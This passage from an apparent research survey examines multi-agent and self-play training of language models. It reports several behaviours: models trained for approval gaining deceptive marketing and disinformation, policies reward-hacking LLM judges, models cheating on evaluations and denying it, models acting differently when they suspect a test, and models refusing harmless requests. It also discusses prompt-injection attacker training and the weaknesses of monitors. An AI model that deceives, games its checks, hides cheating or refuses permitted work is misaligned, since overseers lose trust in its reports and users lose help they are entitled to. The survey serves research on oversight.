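| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
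| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the instructions told the models to remain truthful. The percentages don't show how common the misconduct was initially, so the near-tripling of disinformation on social media could have started from a low rate. The audiences were also simulated, and real customers or voters might be harder or easier to fool.

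A simple game shows how competition can have this effect. Suppose two sellers with equally good products each win half the customers when both are honest. A seller who exaggerates wins 60% against an honest rival, leaving the rival with 40%. If both exaggerate, each wins 50% again. Each seller therefore wins more customers by exaggerating, whatever the other does, so both exaggerate and neither sells more than before.

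Honesty becomes the better strategy if a rival can expose the exaggeration and being caught cuts the exaggerating seller's share to 40%. Debate relies on rivals exposing each other in this way. When several stories or sales pitches are only ranked side by side, the judge has to notice the problem without help. Competition for a judge's approval is therefore safer when the competitors can examine one another's claims and the judge can tell a sound objection from a false one.

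SpyRL and the tournament methods fall somewhere in between. Their agents compete to produce writing that other models rate highly, so they have the same incentive to mislead as El and Zou's sellers. But they work on tasks such as summaries and stories, where misleading may help less than it does in a sales pitch.

### Losing safe habits in a closed group

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests and admit uncertainty before they train it on difficult tasks. If a group of models then rewards only the quality of answers, its training may not preserve these habits. The Price equation suggests that a safe habit will spread if it is associated with higher rewards, drift if it is unrelated to rewards, and decline if it lowers them.

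Suppose a model mentions its doubts in 90% of the answers where it should. Its peers score these answers 0.55 on average and more confident ones 0.65, and the scores are used as rewards. If each training round weights answers in proportion to their rewards, the share that mention doubts falls to 63% after 10 rounds and 24% after 20. Each round changes the model only a little, and this can happen even if no agent prefers dishonesty.

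The data-processing inequality applies here too, because what developers consider acceptable is a fact about the world outside the group. Once every agent has lost part of that information, the group can't recover it on its own. If one agent still has it, the others can relearn it only if the rewards favour that agent's answers.

The outcome therefore depends partly on how the models behave when training starts. For example, Qiu and colleagues' peer-prediction scores favoured honesty when most of the group was honest, but could favour the liars once half of the group lied. Well-behaved models might strengthen one another's good habits if those habits help earn rewards.

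In the closed training loops that Wang, Li and colleagues studied, accuracy rose for several rounds before it fell. If safe behaviour followed a similar course, a developer who tested for it only in the early rounds would miss the decline.

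## Tying the group to signals from outside it

A closed group can't recover a safe habit that all its members have lost. As a safeguard, Kim proposes mixing in tasks that a program can check. While a group trains on difficult proofs, the developer would also train it on mathematics problems with known answers. Both kinds of task use the same skills, such as proving an intermediate result or choosing which theorem to apply. Kim expects the checkable problems to bring new information into the group and also to guide the models towards aligned behaviour. The first expectation has better support than the second.

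### How a second task rescued a model's reasoning

Kim bases the idea on earlier work with a single small model. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a method called TARS to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to think about whether a request is harmful before answering it. In early runs, they used only harmful prompts and rewarded only safe answers. The reward soon stopped rising, the responses became much shorter, and the model started refusing harmless requests. For example, it declined to explain how to shoot a goal in football because of possible injuries.

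A blanket refusal is a safe answer to any harmful prompt, so reasoning about the particular request earned no extra reward. The model converged on the shortest reasoning in its preparatory training examples. When some of those examples had no reasoning, it stopped reasoning altogether.

The researchers fixed this by adding harmless requests with a different reward:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} \cdot \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ r_{\text{task}} & \text{if the prompt is harmless} \end{cases}$$

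Here $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the model separates its reasoning from its answer and 0 otherwise. For $r_{\text{safety}}$, a moderation service rates the answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. If the highest rating is below 0.1, $r_{\text{safety}}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 1 minus that rating. For $r_{\text{task}}$, a reward model scores how well the answer does what the user asked. Each run used 2,000 prompts, of which between 10% and 90% were harmful. Half of the harmless prompts, such as a request for a tutorial on parody accounts, sounded dangerous.

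The model reasoned longer when a run contained more harmless prompts. With an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it answered the football question. It also reasoned longer about unclear cases, averaging 290 tokens on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice it wasn't qualified to give. The researchers then attacked it with PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. Among responses with properly formatted reasoning, TARS resisted 94% of these attacks, compared with 73% for a model trained only to imitate written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

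This supports Kim's plan less than it first appears to. Kim's proposal describes the added reward as verifiable, but it came from a reward model trained on preferences, not from an answer key. Kim and colleagues also applied that reward model to the harmful prompts and got nearly the same trade-off between safety and needless refusals. Training apparently required a reward that a blanket refusal couldn't earn, and a second task was one way to provide it. A group of weak provers has no such reward for its proofs, though, so a second task may be the only option.

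### Skill may carry over without honesty

The TARS experiments measured safety, refusals and accuracy on three benchmarks, but not honesty. The paper presents its football answer as a success, but that answer advises against aiming for the back of the net, claiming that referees penalise it, and recommends aiming for the top of the crossbar. One answer from a very small model can't prove much, but it shows that a reward for helpfulness can restore a model's effort without making its answers true.

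An answer key checks only the final answer, not the rest of what the model writes. In the earlier example of overconfident advice, one round of training raised the overconfident share from 50% to about 58%. If half of the training consisted of mathematics problems with an average reward of 0.6, regardless of tone, the share would still rise, to about 54%. The mathematics problems dilute the incentive to sound overconfident, but they don't penalize overconfidence. This calculation also assumes that the model uses the same tone for both kinds of task. If it learns to sound certain only when peers are grading, the mathematics problems have no effect on the habit.

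A developer could use the checkable problems to reward honesty more directly. Suppose the model has to state the probability $p$ that its answer is correct, and receives a reward of $1 - (p - o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A model that is right 60% of the time receives 0.76 on average by stating 60%, and 0.67 by stating 90%. Reporting its confidence honestly therefore gets the model the highest average reward, at least on problems with a key. This doesn't guarantee that the model will be as honest about its confidence in an essay, where nobody can work out $o$. The late o3 checkpoint in Højmark and colleagues' study mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly broke it otherwise.

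Mixing in tasks also has risks. If a task's check has a loophole, the model learns to exploit loopholes, and more varied training may favour reward-seeking. A small set of carefully tested problems may therefore be better than a large set of hastily built ones.

### What the reference-model penalty can and can't limit

Another way to preserve good habits is to use the KL penalty to keep each model close to the version that had them. If training could find the best possible policy under a penalty with weight $\beta$, the result would be

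$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

An answer therefore becomes more likely if it earns a high reward, but it starts from the probability that the reference model gave it.

This does limit how far behaviour can change on the training prompts. Suppose the reference model uses some trick in one answer out of 1,000. If the divergence stays below 0.1 nats per answer (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the policy can't use the trick in more than about 4% of answers. Using it every time requires a divergence of at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. But divergence adds up over an answer, so a drift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is more than enough for the policy to use the trick every time.

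Whether the policy makes that change depends on how much reward the trick adds. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for always using it is 0.69 points of reward, which won't prevent it if the trick adds two points on a judge's 0-to-9 scale. (This comparison ignores GRPO's rescaling of rewards.) With DeepSeek-R1's weight of 0.001, the penalty is 0.007 points.

The penalty also measures changes in wording regardless of their consequences. If the reference model calls a risky plan "safe" half the time, always doing so adds only 0.69 nats of divergence, less than a new writing style might add. The developer also measures the divergence only on the training prompts, so the model may behave quite differently on other prompts.

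Liu and colleagues tested the penalty by training a Llama policy at weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, using their largest judge that scored answers without reasoning first. Reward hacking followed a similar pattern in every run. They note that Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found no measurable benefit in 2023. The experiment covers only one judge and one starting model. A much heavier penalty would presumably stop the hacking by preventing most of the learning too. A light penalty is still useful for keeping text readable, as in Language Self-Play, but it does little to stop a policy from exploiting a judge's weakness.

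### Frozen, co-trained and refreshed judges

A frozen judge gives the developer a fixed standard that the policy can't corrupt, but the policy has the whole training run to find the judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that a larger frozen judge only delayed the hacking. They also varied how long the judge reasoned, training three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring. The policies trained with the 43-token judge hacked their rewards more severely than those trained with the 200-token judge, while the 982-token judge led to the highest scores from the large judge. However, the Llama policy earned its high scores by refusing harmless requests, so those scores aren't evidence that its answers improved.

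A judge that trains alongside the policy can adapt as the policy finds new ways to exploit it. RLAC's trained critic kept finding faults that a frozen one missed, but it also had a validator to confirm its claims. The judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* was corrected only by another copy of the same model, and its scores gradually rose. When nothing outside the group corrects the judge, it and the policy can drift together without anyone noticing, because rewards stay high.

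A compromise is to freeze the judge for a while, have people label some of the policy's latest answers, retrain the judge on those labels, and repeat. DeepSeekMath-V2 came close to this by retraining its verifier on new proofs as the generator improved. Liu and colleagues tested only frozen judges, but they conclude that more robust judging will probably need adversarial training, updated instructions and several judges working together.

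Training a judge on new labels seems to help more than rewriting its instructions. Liu and colleagues' judge was already told to mark down any answer written to manipulate it, and rewriting the instructions to address the policy's trick didn't help. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that some judges accept an answer that contains only the opening words of a solution. Reward models trained on such fragments, labelled as incorrect, almost never accepted them. The survey also reports that changing the prompt template alone can shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so instructions matter, but their effect is hard to predict.

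Retraining can only fix tricks that someone has noticed, and its timing matters. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI of a similar problem with monitors for AI coding agents. When a company switches to a new model, the monitor keeps judging it by the old model's behaviour until someone updates the rules. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes even more often, at every step. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the large judge's scores suddenly began to climb much faster, so it may be better to collect labels when scores jump than on a fixed timetable.

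### How many labels it takes to notice a worse judge

Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer and is wrong 10% of the time when training starts. The developer wants to know if its error rate has risen to 20%. People check a random sample of its latest verdicts, and the developer stops training if they find too many errors. A standard approximation for the number of labels is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

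where $p_0$ is 0.1 and $p_1$ is 0.2. The values of $z$ come from the normal distribution and depend on how often the developer accepts a false alarm or a missed problem. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the change, they are 1.645 and 0.842. The fraction is then (0.494 + 0.337)/0.1, or 8.3, and its square is about 69 labels.

The next table gives more exact figures for three sample sizes.

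| Verdicts checked | Errors that stop training | False alarm if the rate is still 10% | Caught if the rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 2% | 56% |
| 100 | 16 | 4% | 87% |
| 200 | 28 | 4% | 99% |

One audit of 100 verdicts is practical for many tasks, but a training run needs several. If each audit has a 4% chance of a false alarm, a developer who runs 20 has a 56% chance of stopping at least once without cause. Checking 200 verdicts per audit and stopping at 32 errors lowers that chance to about 10%, and each audit still catches a doubled error rate 94% of the time. The 20 audits then require 4,000 labels. If an expert needs two hours to check a proof, that is 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

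The calculation also assumes that the people are always right. If they make independent mistakes on 10% of answers, they will disagree with the judge 18% of the time at first and 26% after the judge gets worse. This smaller difference is harder to detect, so the number of labels needed rises from 69 to about 157. More labels don't help on tasks that no person can evaluate.

An average error rate can also hide a new trick. If the policy uses the trick in 2% of its answers, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one example, but two extra errors look like chance variation. Someone has to read the mistakes as well as count them. It makes sense to read some of the highest-scoring answers too, because training reinforces them.

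### Detecting drift without an answer key

The easiest check is to include some tasks whose answers the developer knows but doesn't use to compute rewards. If accuracy on these tasks falls while rewards rise, something has gone wrong. Shafayat and colleagues needed answers to only 1% of their problems, or about 174, to find the point where self-training began to fail. But judges tend to be most reliable on tasks with known answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that judges are much easier to manipulate on language tasks such as translation than on mathematics, so a judge could stay reliable on the tasks used for the check while the policy learns to fool it on essays.

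Planting errors makes the check more like the real task. A developer can remove a necessary step from a sound proof, or insert a false figure into a research report, and see whether the judge notices. If the judge used to catch 45 out of 50 planted errors and now catches 30, it needs retraining, even if nobody knows how good the original reports were.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar with a monitor for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, running it on cases that people had already found to estimate how many it missed. If such a monitor catches 80% of known cases and flags 40 new ones, there are probably about 50 new cases in total, assuming that they are as easy to spot as the known ones. Unknown cases are likely to be harder to spot, and AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. Planted errors have the same limitation, because a policy trained against a judge makes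 the kinds of error that this judge overlooks.

A second judge from another model family can warn of errors without human labels. If two judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of answers. If the first judge's error rate then doubles because of a trick that works only on it, they disagree on 26%. If the policy instead finds a trick that fools both judges and uses it in a tenth of its answers, they agree on all of those answers, so disagreement falls from 18% to about 16% while the first judge's error rate rises to 19%. Rising disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but the judges may still be wrong when it stays low.

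The same trick can fool different judges. Liu and colleagues' policy trained with a Qwen judge and also fooled GPT-4.1. The two judges weren't entirely unrelated, though, because the Qwen judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b, which comes from the same company as GPT-4.1. The security survey describes broader tests of 15 attacks on 12 judge models, which found weaknesses across model families. Because different models often share errors, a second judge is more useful for choosing which answers people should read than for replacing human review.

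Human audits also have limits. According to Help Net Security, people in Anthropic's monitoring process for its coding agents review about 30 summaries a week. At that pace, 4,000 labels would take more than two and a half years. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also found that reviewers tend to accept an agent's own explanation of its work, so an auditor should probably read the answer before the model's account of it. They also describe how, over time, a blind spot that agents share can end up in the tests meant to catch it, because agents write tests that later agents and reviewers rely on. A group that writes its own checklists could have the same problem with those checklists.

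Asking a model whether it cheated cannot replace an audit. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating. When asked, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't settle whether they had cheated either. Some wrote very little about the step in question, and others recognised that an action might be cheating and did it anyway. More capable models did not cheat more, which AISI takes to mean that training matters more than ability.

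### Models that suspect a test

These checks work best if a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks someone is checking. They also depend on people being able to tell what the model is doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from pre-release tests of models, that this is getting more difficult. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

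A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects some checks more than others. A mathematics problem with a hidden answer key can look exactly like the rest of the training, and the model expects a grade either way. A staged chance to deceive a user is easier to recognise as a test, and a model that behaves well only when it expects a grade will pass if it recognises one. The developer then learns how the model behaves when it thinks it is being watched, but it may behave differently with a real user.

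Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a tool from Anthropic that translates a model's internal activity into text. One part describes the activity, another reconstructs the activity from that description, and the two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In 10 of them, the descriptions showed signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognised a test, although in most of the evaluations the model almost never said so.

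Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. The Decoder also describes an earlier study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding them made it rarer.

Tools that read internal activity could therefore reveal drift that doesn't show in the answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved towards such monitoring partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Lindsey sees an urgent need to improve and evaluate these monitors as well as deploy them, so a developer shouldn't rely on them alone. If a developer used the monitors' readings as rewards, the policy might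 learn to produce harmless readings without behaving any better. It seems safer to keep the readings out of the rewards and use them to choose which answers people should examine.

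## Training agents together on safety and conflicting values

Researchers have also designed games to teach alignment. In some, a model learns to behave safely by facing an attacker or taking advice from a partner, and in others it learns to handle disagreement by negotiating. Safety tasks rarely have an answer key, so most of these games still depend on a judge.

### An attacker that keeps changing

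Developers often collect requests that trick a model into giving harmful answers, then train it to refuse them. Once the model refuses every request in the collection, all its answers earn full reward and it learns nothing more, though a real attacker could try something new. An attacker trained alongside the model can earn more reward by finding new tactics when the old ones stop working.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game of this kind called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both sides. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent or a harmless one to look suspicious. The defender answers, and a frozen classifier called WildGuard labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender's reward has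 one part for avoiding harm and one for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth one point, the rewards are as follows.

| Request | Defender's answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe partial help | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 |
| Harmless | Help | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker gets the negative of this reward, plus a bonus for keeping the intent of the original request. Half of the original requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything, which is what the model did in the early TARS runs. The reward also discourages safe partial help, even when it would help the user more than a refusal.

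The next table compares self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, using Qwen2.5-14B and disguised requests from a test called WildJailbreak.

| Training | Harmful requests that got harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 0.8% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 1.2% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 3.1% |

Both trained models also practised on ordinary conversations. Without that practice, self-play cut the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.9% to 21.0%.

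The attacker and the defender both have to keep learning. When the attacker trained against a frozen defender, it used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, but in self-play no tactic made up more than 30% of them.

The gains partly carried over to attacks unlike those in training. Training cut the success rate of PAIR, the automated attack also used to test TARS, from 21.8% to 10.8% on the 14-billion-parameter model. X-Teaming spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, while the attacker in training had only one. It still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

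Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove that a defender at equilibrium answers every request safely, according to the reward model. A refusal scores zero, so a defender that scored below zero on some request could do better by refusing it. But training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

### Who checks the safety judge

In debate, a critic can show the judge what is wrong with an answer. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker only writes the request, and it earns no reward when the classifier mistakes the resulting harmful answer for a safe one. So neither player has a reason to expose the classifier's errors.

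Liu, Jiang and colleagues argue that the model did not merely learn to score well with WildGuard. A version trained with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, did better on 8 of 11 safety measures, and other judge models scored the PAIR and X-Teaming attacks. This is decent evidence that the model wasn't exploiting a flaw in only one judge, but weaker evidence that it wasn't exploiting a flaw several judges share, like the one that let a policy trained with a Qwen judge get undeserved high scores from GPT-4.1.

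An outside test found smaller gains. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, attacked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version with PAIR. The attack succeeded 37.2% of the time, compared with 45.0% against the original model. Liu, Jiang and colleagues had reported a fall from 30.5% to 18.5%.

Paulus and colleagues propose AdvGame, a game with separate models for attacker and defender. They argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can win by getting the defender to write gibberish. AdvGame's attacker wins only if the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers on two tests when the researchers changed one part of the method at a time.

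| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores answers separately | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| Latest models, not averages of recent versions, write the training examples | 19.9% | 49.5% |

Using an attacker that learns helped, but the form of the judge's verdict and the stability of training mattered more. Paulus and colleagues suspect that separate scores are easier to exploit.

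The safety gains came with more needless refusals, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. On harmless WildJailbreak requests, compliance fell from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen and from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama. Paulus and colleagues call the drop slight, which fits the Qwen result but not the Llama one. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests, however, Llama complied a little more often than before.

### Attack training at a larger scale

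OpenAI has used attacker-defender training on its released models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker, starting from GPT-5.5, to carry out *prompt injections*, which plant instructions in material such as web pages or emails to hijack a model that reads them. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

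In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. Later versions of the attacker beat earlier ones against nearly all versions of the defender, so the attacker didn't seem to lose earlier skills. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which studies the same problem at a smaller scale, found that training both sides with GRPO can work but tends to make attacks less varied, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones.

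Some prompt injections are easier to judge than harmful advice. If the defender is told to keep a PIN secret, a program can check whether it revealed the PIN. But attackers learned to exploit these programs too. In one task, the rules banned Unicode symbols, so an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The program counted the reply as a violation, even though the defender had done nothing unsafe.

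OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues kept some types of task, including all agentic coding, out of this training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks on each held-out set, and up to 89% on one. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming contest, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the contest, although one was at first wrongly graded as a success.

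The human attacks came from a different source than the training attacks, but the people who wrote them couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt, but GPT-5.6 had already trained against it. A new attacker with time to study the model would be a harder test. GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in many other ways, so a smaller controlled experiment gives better evidence that self-play itself helps. In that experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a frozen one.

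### A partner that gives safety advice

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, replace the attacker with an adviser. Their method, WaltzRL, trains two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. A *conversation agent* answers the user, and a *feedback agent* labels the answer as unsafe, needlessly refusing or satisfactory. If the answer isn't satisfactory, the feedback agent writes advice and the conversation agent revises it. For instance, if the conversation agent refuses to say how to steal someone's heart, the feedback agent can point out that the question is about romance.

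The conversation agent gets a reward of 1 if a judge model finds its answer both safe and not needlessly refusing, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward is

$$R_f = \alpha\,(R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})\,R_{\text{label}} + \lambda R_{\text{label}} + \gamma R_{\text{format}}$$

Here $R_{\text{before}}$ and $R_{\text{after}}$ are the conversation agent's rewards before and after the advice. $R_{\text{label}}$ is 1 if the feedback agent's labels match the judge's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if a program can read its output. As in CoNL, the adviser earns a reward when its partner improves, but here the judge scores each answer separately, so the reward doesn't depend on a ranking.

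Zhang and colleagues intend the difference to penalise advice that spoils a good answer, but the formula as printed never applies that penalty. The feedback agent gives advice only after labelling an answer as bad. If the answer was good, that label is wrong, so $R_{\text{label}}$ is 0 and the penalty disappears.

In the first stage of training, when the conversation agent is frozen, a wrong label still lowers the feedback agent's reward by $\lambda$. In the second stage, both agents learn and $\lambda$ is 0, so the feedback agent is penalized no more for intervening on a good answer than for leaving it alone. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the feedback agent intervened on 29.9% of prompts after the first stage and 43.1% after the second. One would expect fewer interventions after the second stage, because it also improved the conversation agent's first answers.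 The lack of a penalty may explain the increase.

The table shows average results across three sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones. A safety filter is a separate model that replaces any answer it flags with a refusal.

| Method | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Untrained model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model trained with the judge's reward | 12.2% | 8.6% |
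| The same trained model with a safety filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter reduces unsafe answers but adds needless refusals, because it can block an answer but can't repair it. Training a single model achieves most of the reduction in refusals, so the adviser mainly improves safety. The adviser also stays in use after training, which adds some computation to every user question.

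Rewarding the feedback agent for the change in the answer also seems to reduce unsafe answers. When Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded it for the quality of the revised answer, unsafe answers rose from 3.7% to 8.4%, while needless refusals fell slightly, from 7.6% to 6.7%.

WaltzRL's safety gains held on FORTRESS, which supplied no training prompts. Unsafe answers fell from 40.4% to 6.2%, compared with 22.8% for the single trained model. The evidence on refusals is weaker. Refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench, which supplied training prompts, but only from 6.0% to 5.4% on FORTRESS, where there was little room to improve.

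When agents cooperate, there is no opponent to object to a bad answer. Both agents are rewarded when the judge approves a revision, even if the judge is wrong. The feedback agent sometimes wrote out the exact words its partner should use, so a phrase that fools the judge could pass directly from one agent to the other. The conversation agent could also collude by starting with a bad answer to help its partner, but its own training discourages this by rewarding good first answers.

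### Weak teachers and a strong student

In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) studied how weaker models might align a stronger one. The weaker models, the teachers, had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the student was Llama 2 70B. The teachers first learned from human-approved answers to half of the questions. They then answered the other half, and the student learned from those answers.

After that, the models taught one another for three rounds. The student trained to prefer a teacher's answer to a bad answer from a copy of itself that had learned bad behaviour. Each teacher trained to prefer the student's answers to its own bad answers. With several teachers, the student used the teacher's answer that was least surprising under its own predicted probabilities.

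A separate reward model scored the student's answers on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. The average score was 49.4 after ordinary training on the teachers' answers and rose to 67.9 with MACPO. A version of self-rewarding training peaked at 56.6, and human raters also preferred MACPO's answers to those from self-rewarding training. With three teachers, the student kept improving through the third round, but with only one it got worse after the second round.

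The method assumes that another model's answer is better than a deliberately bad one, rather than relying on a judge that could be misled to set the rewards. This assumption is usually true, but the better answer can still be bad. If the teachers and the student share a fault, they will teach it to one another, and choosing the least surprising answer may make this more likely.

I now read MACPO mainly as early evidence that using several different teachers can delay a decline, which fits the later results from Co-RL. It provides little evidence about supervising a current frontier model. One of the teachers, Llama 3 8B, was from a newer generation than the student, so the gap in ability may have been smaller than the gap in size. The tests also used the same kinds of conversation as the training, and the student had no incentive to deceive its teachers.

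### Negotiating between conflicting values

The methods above assume that people agree on what a good answer is. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on dilemmas where two parties want different things. Qwen3-14B plays one party and a frozen copy plays the other. They get opposing aims, such as spending as little as possible and buying the best. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the 1,100 dilemmas and the 25 pairs of aims.

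The two agents talk for up to seven rounds, and GPT-4o-mini checks after each round whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. If they never agree, the reward is 0. Otherwise, the trained agent writes up the plan and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. GRPO then compares eight negotiations of the same dilemma and updates the model on the dialogue, not the write-up, so that it learns to negotiate rather than to write better summaries.

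The score measures *Collective Agency*, an objective the same researchers introduced in an earlier paper. It combines knowledge, benevolence, power (the ability to carry out intentions) and vitality (the ability to adapt and keep growing). A plan gets a 5 if it clearly advances all four, and at most about a 3 if it relies on trade-offs between them.

On 100 new dilemmas, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97% during training, and the average length fell from 2.3 rounds to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. GPT-5.2 compared the final plans and rated the trained model's way of resolving the conflict above the original model's in 63.0% of the comparisons where it gave a consistent verdict. It did so in 72.8% of such comparisons against a model trained towards Collective Agency without negotiation.

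These dilemmas closely resembled the training ones, though the pairs of aims were new. On open-ended questions with no dispute, the negotiating model's answers beat the original model's on Collective Agency 63.4% of the time with random sampling, but only 51.8% when each model gave its most likely answer. With both methods, they lost to the model trained without negotiation about 60% of the time. The study didn't test which part of the training led to the gains, so practice on dilemmas might have helped even without a second agent.

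The reward is unreliable. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the plans, its scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with GPT-4o-mini's, compared with 0.93 between two of its own runs. Anantaprayoon and colleagues argue that the training signal is still sound because plans with higher scores from one judge got higher scores from the other on average. But GRPO compares eight plans for the same dilemma, and the weak correlation suggests that the judges would often disagree about which are better.

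The researchers chose the objective and two commercial models interpreted it, so the people in a dispute have no say in what counts as a good outcome. The rubric also favors one side in a conflict between a rigid plan and a flexible one, because it rewards adaptability and lists rigidity as one trait of a plan that should score 0.

The judge's instructions also favour solutions that benefit everyone over compromises in which everyone gives something up. Some conflicts have no such solution, as in one sample dilemma with two critically ill patients and one ventilator.

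In another, a therapist's client admits to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model proposes encouraging the client to confess and claims that this ensures the innocent person's release without breaking confidentiality. This works only if the client agrees, so it doesn't resolve the hardest case, in which the client refuses. GPT-5.2 rated this answer above the original model's, partly because the original model's answer promised too much about freeing the prisoner, although the trained model's answer made the same promise.
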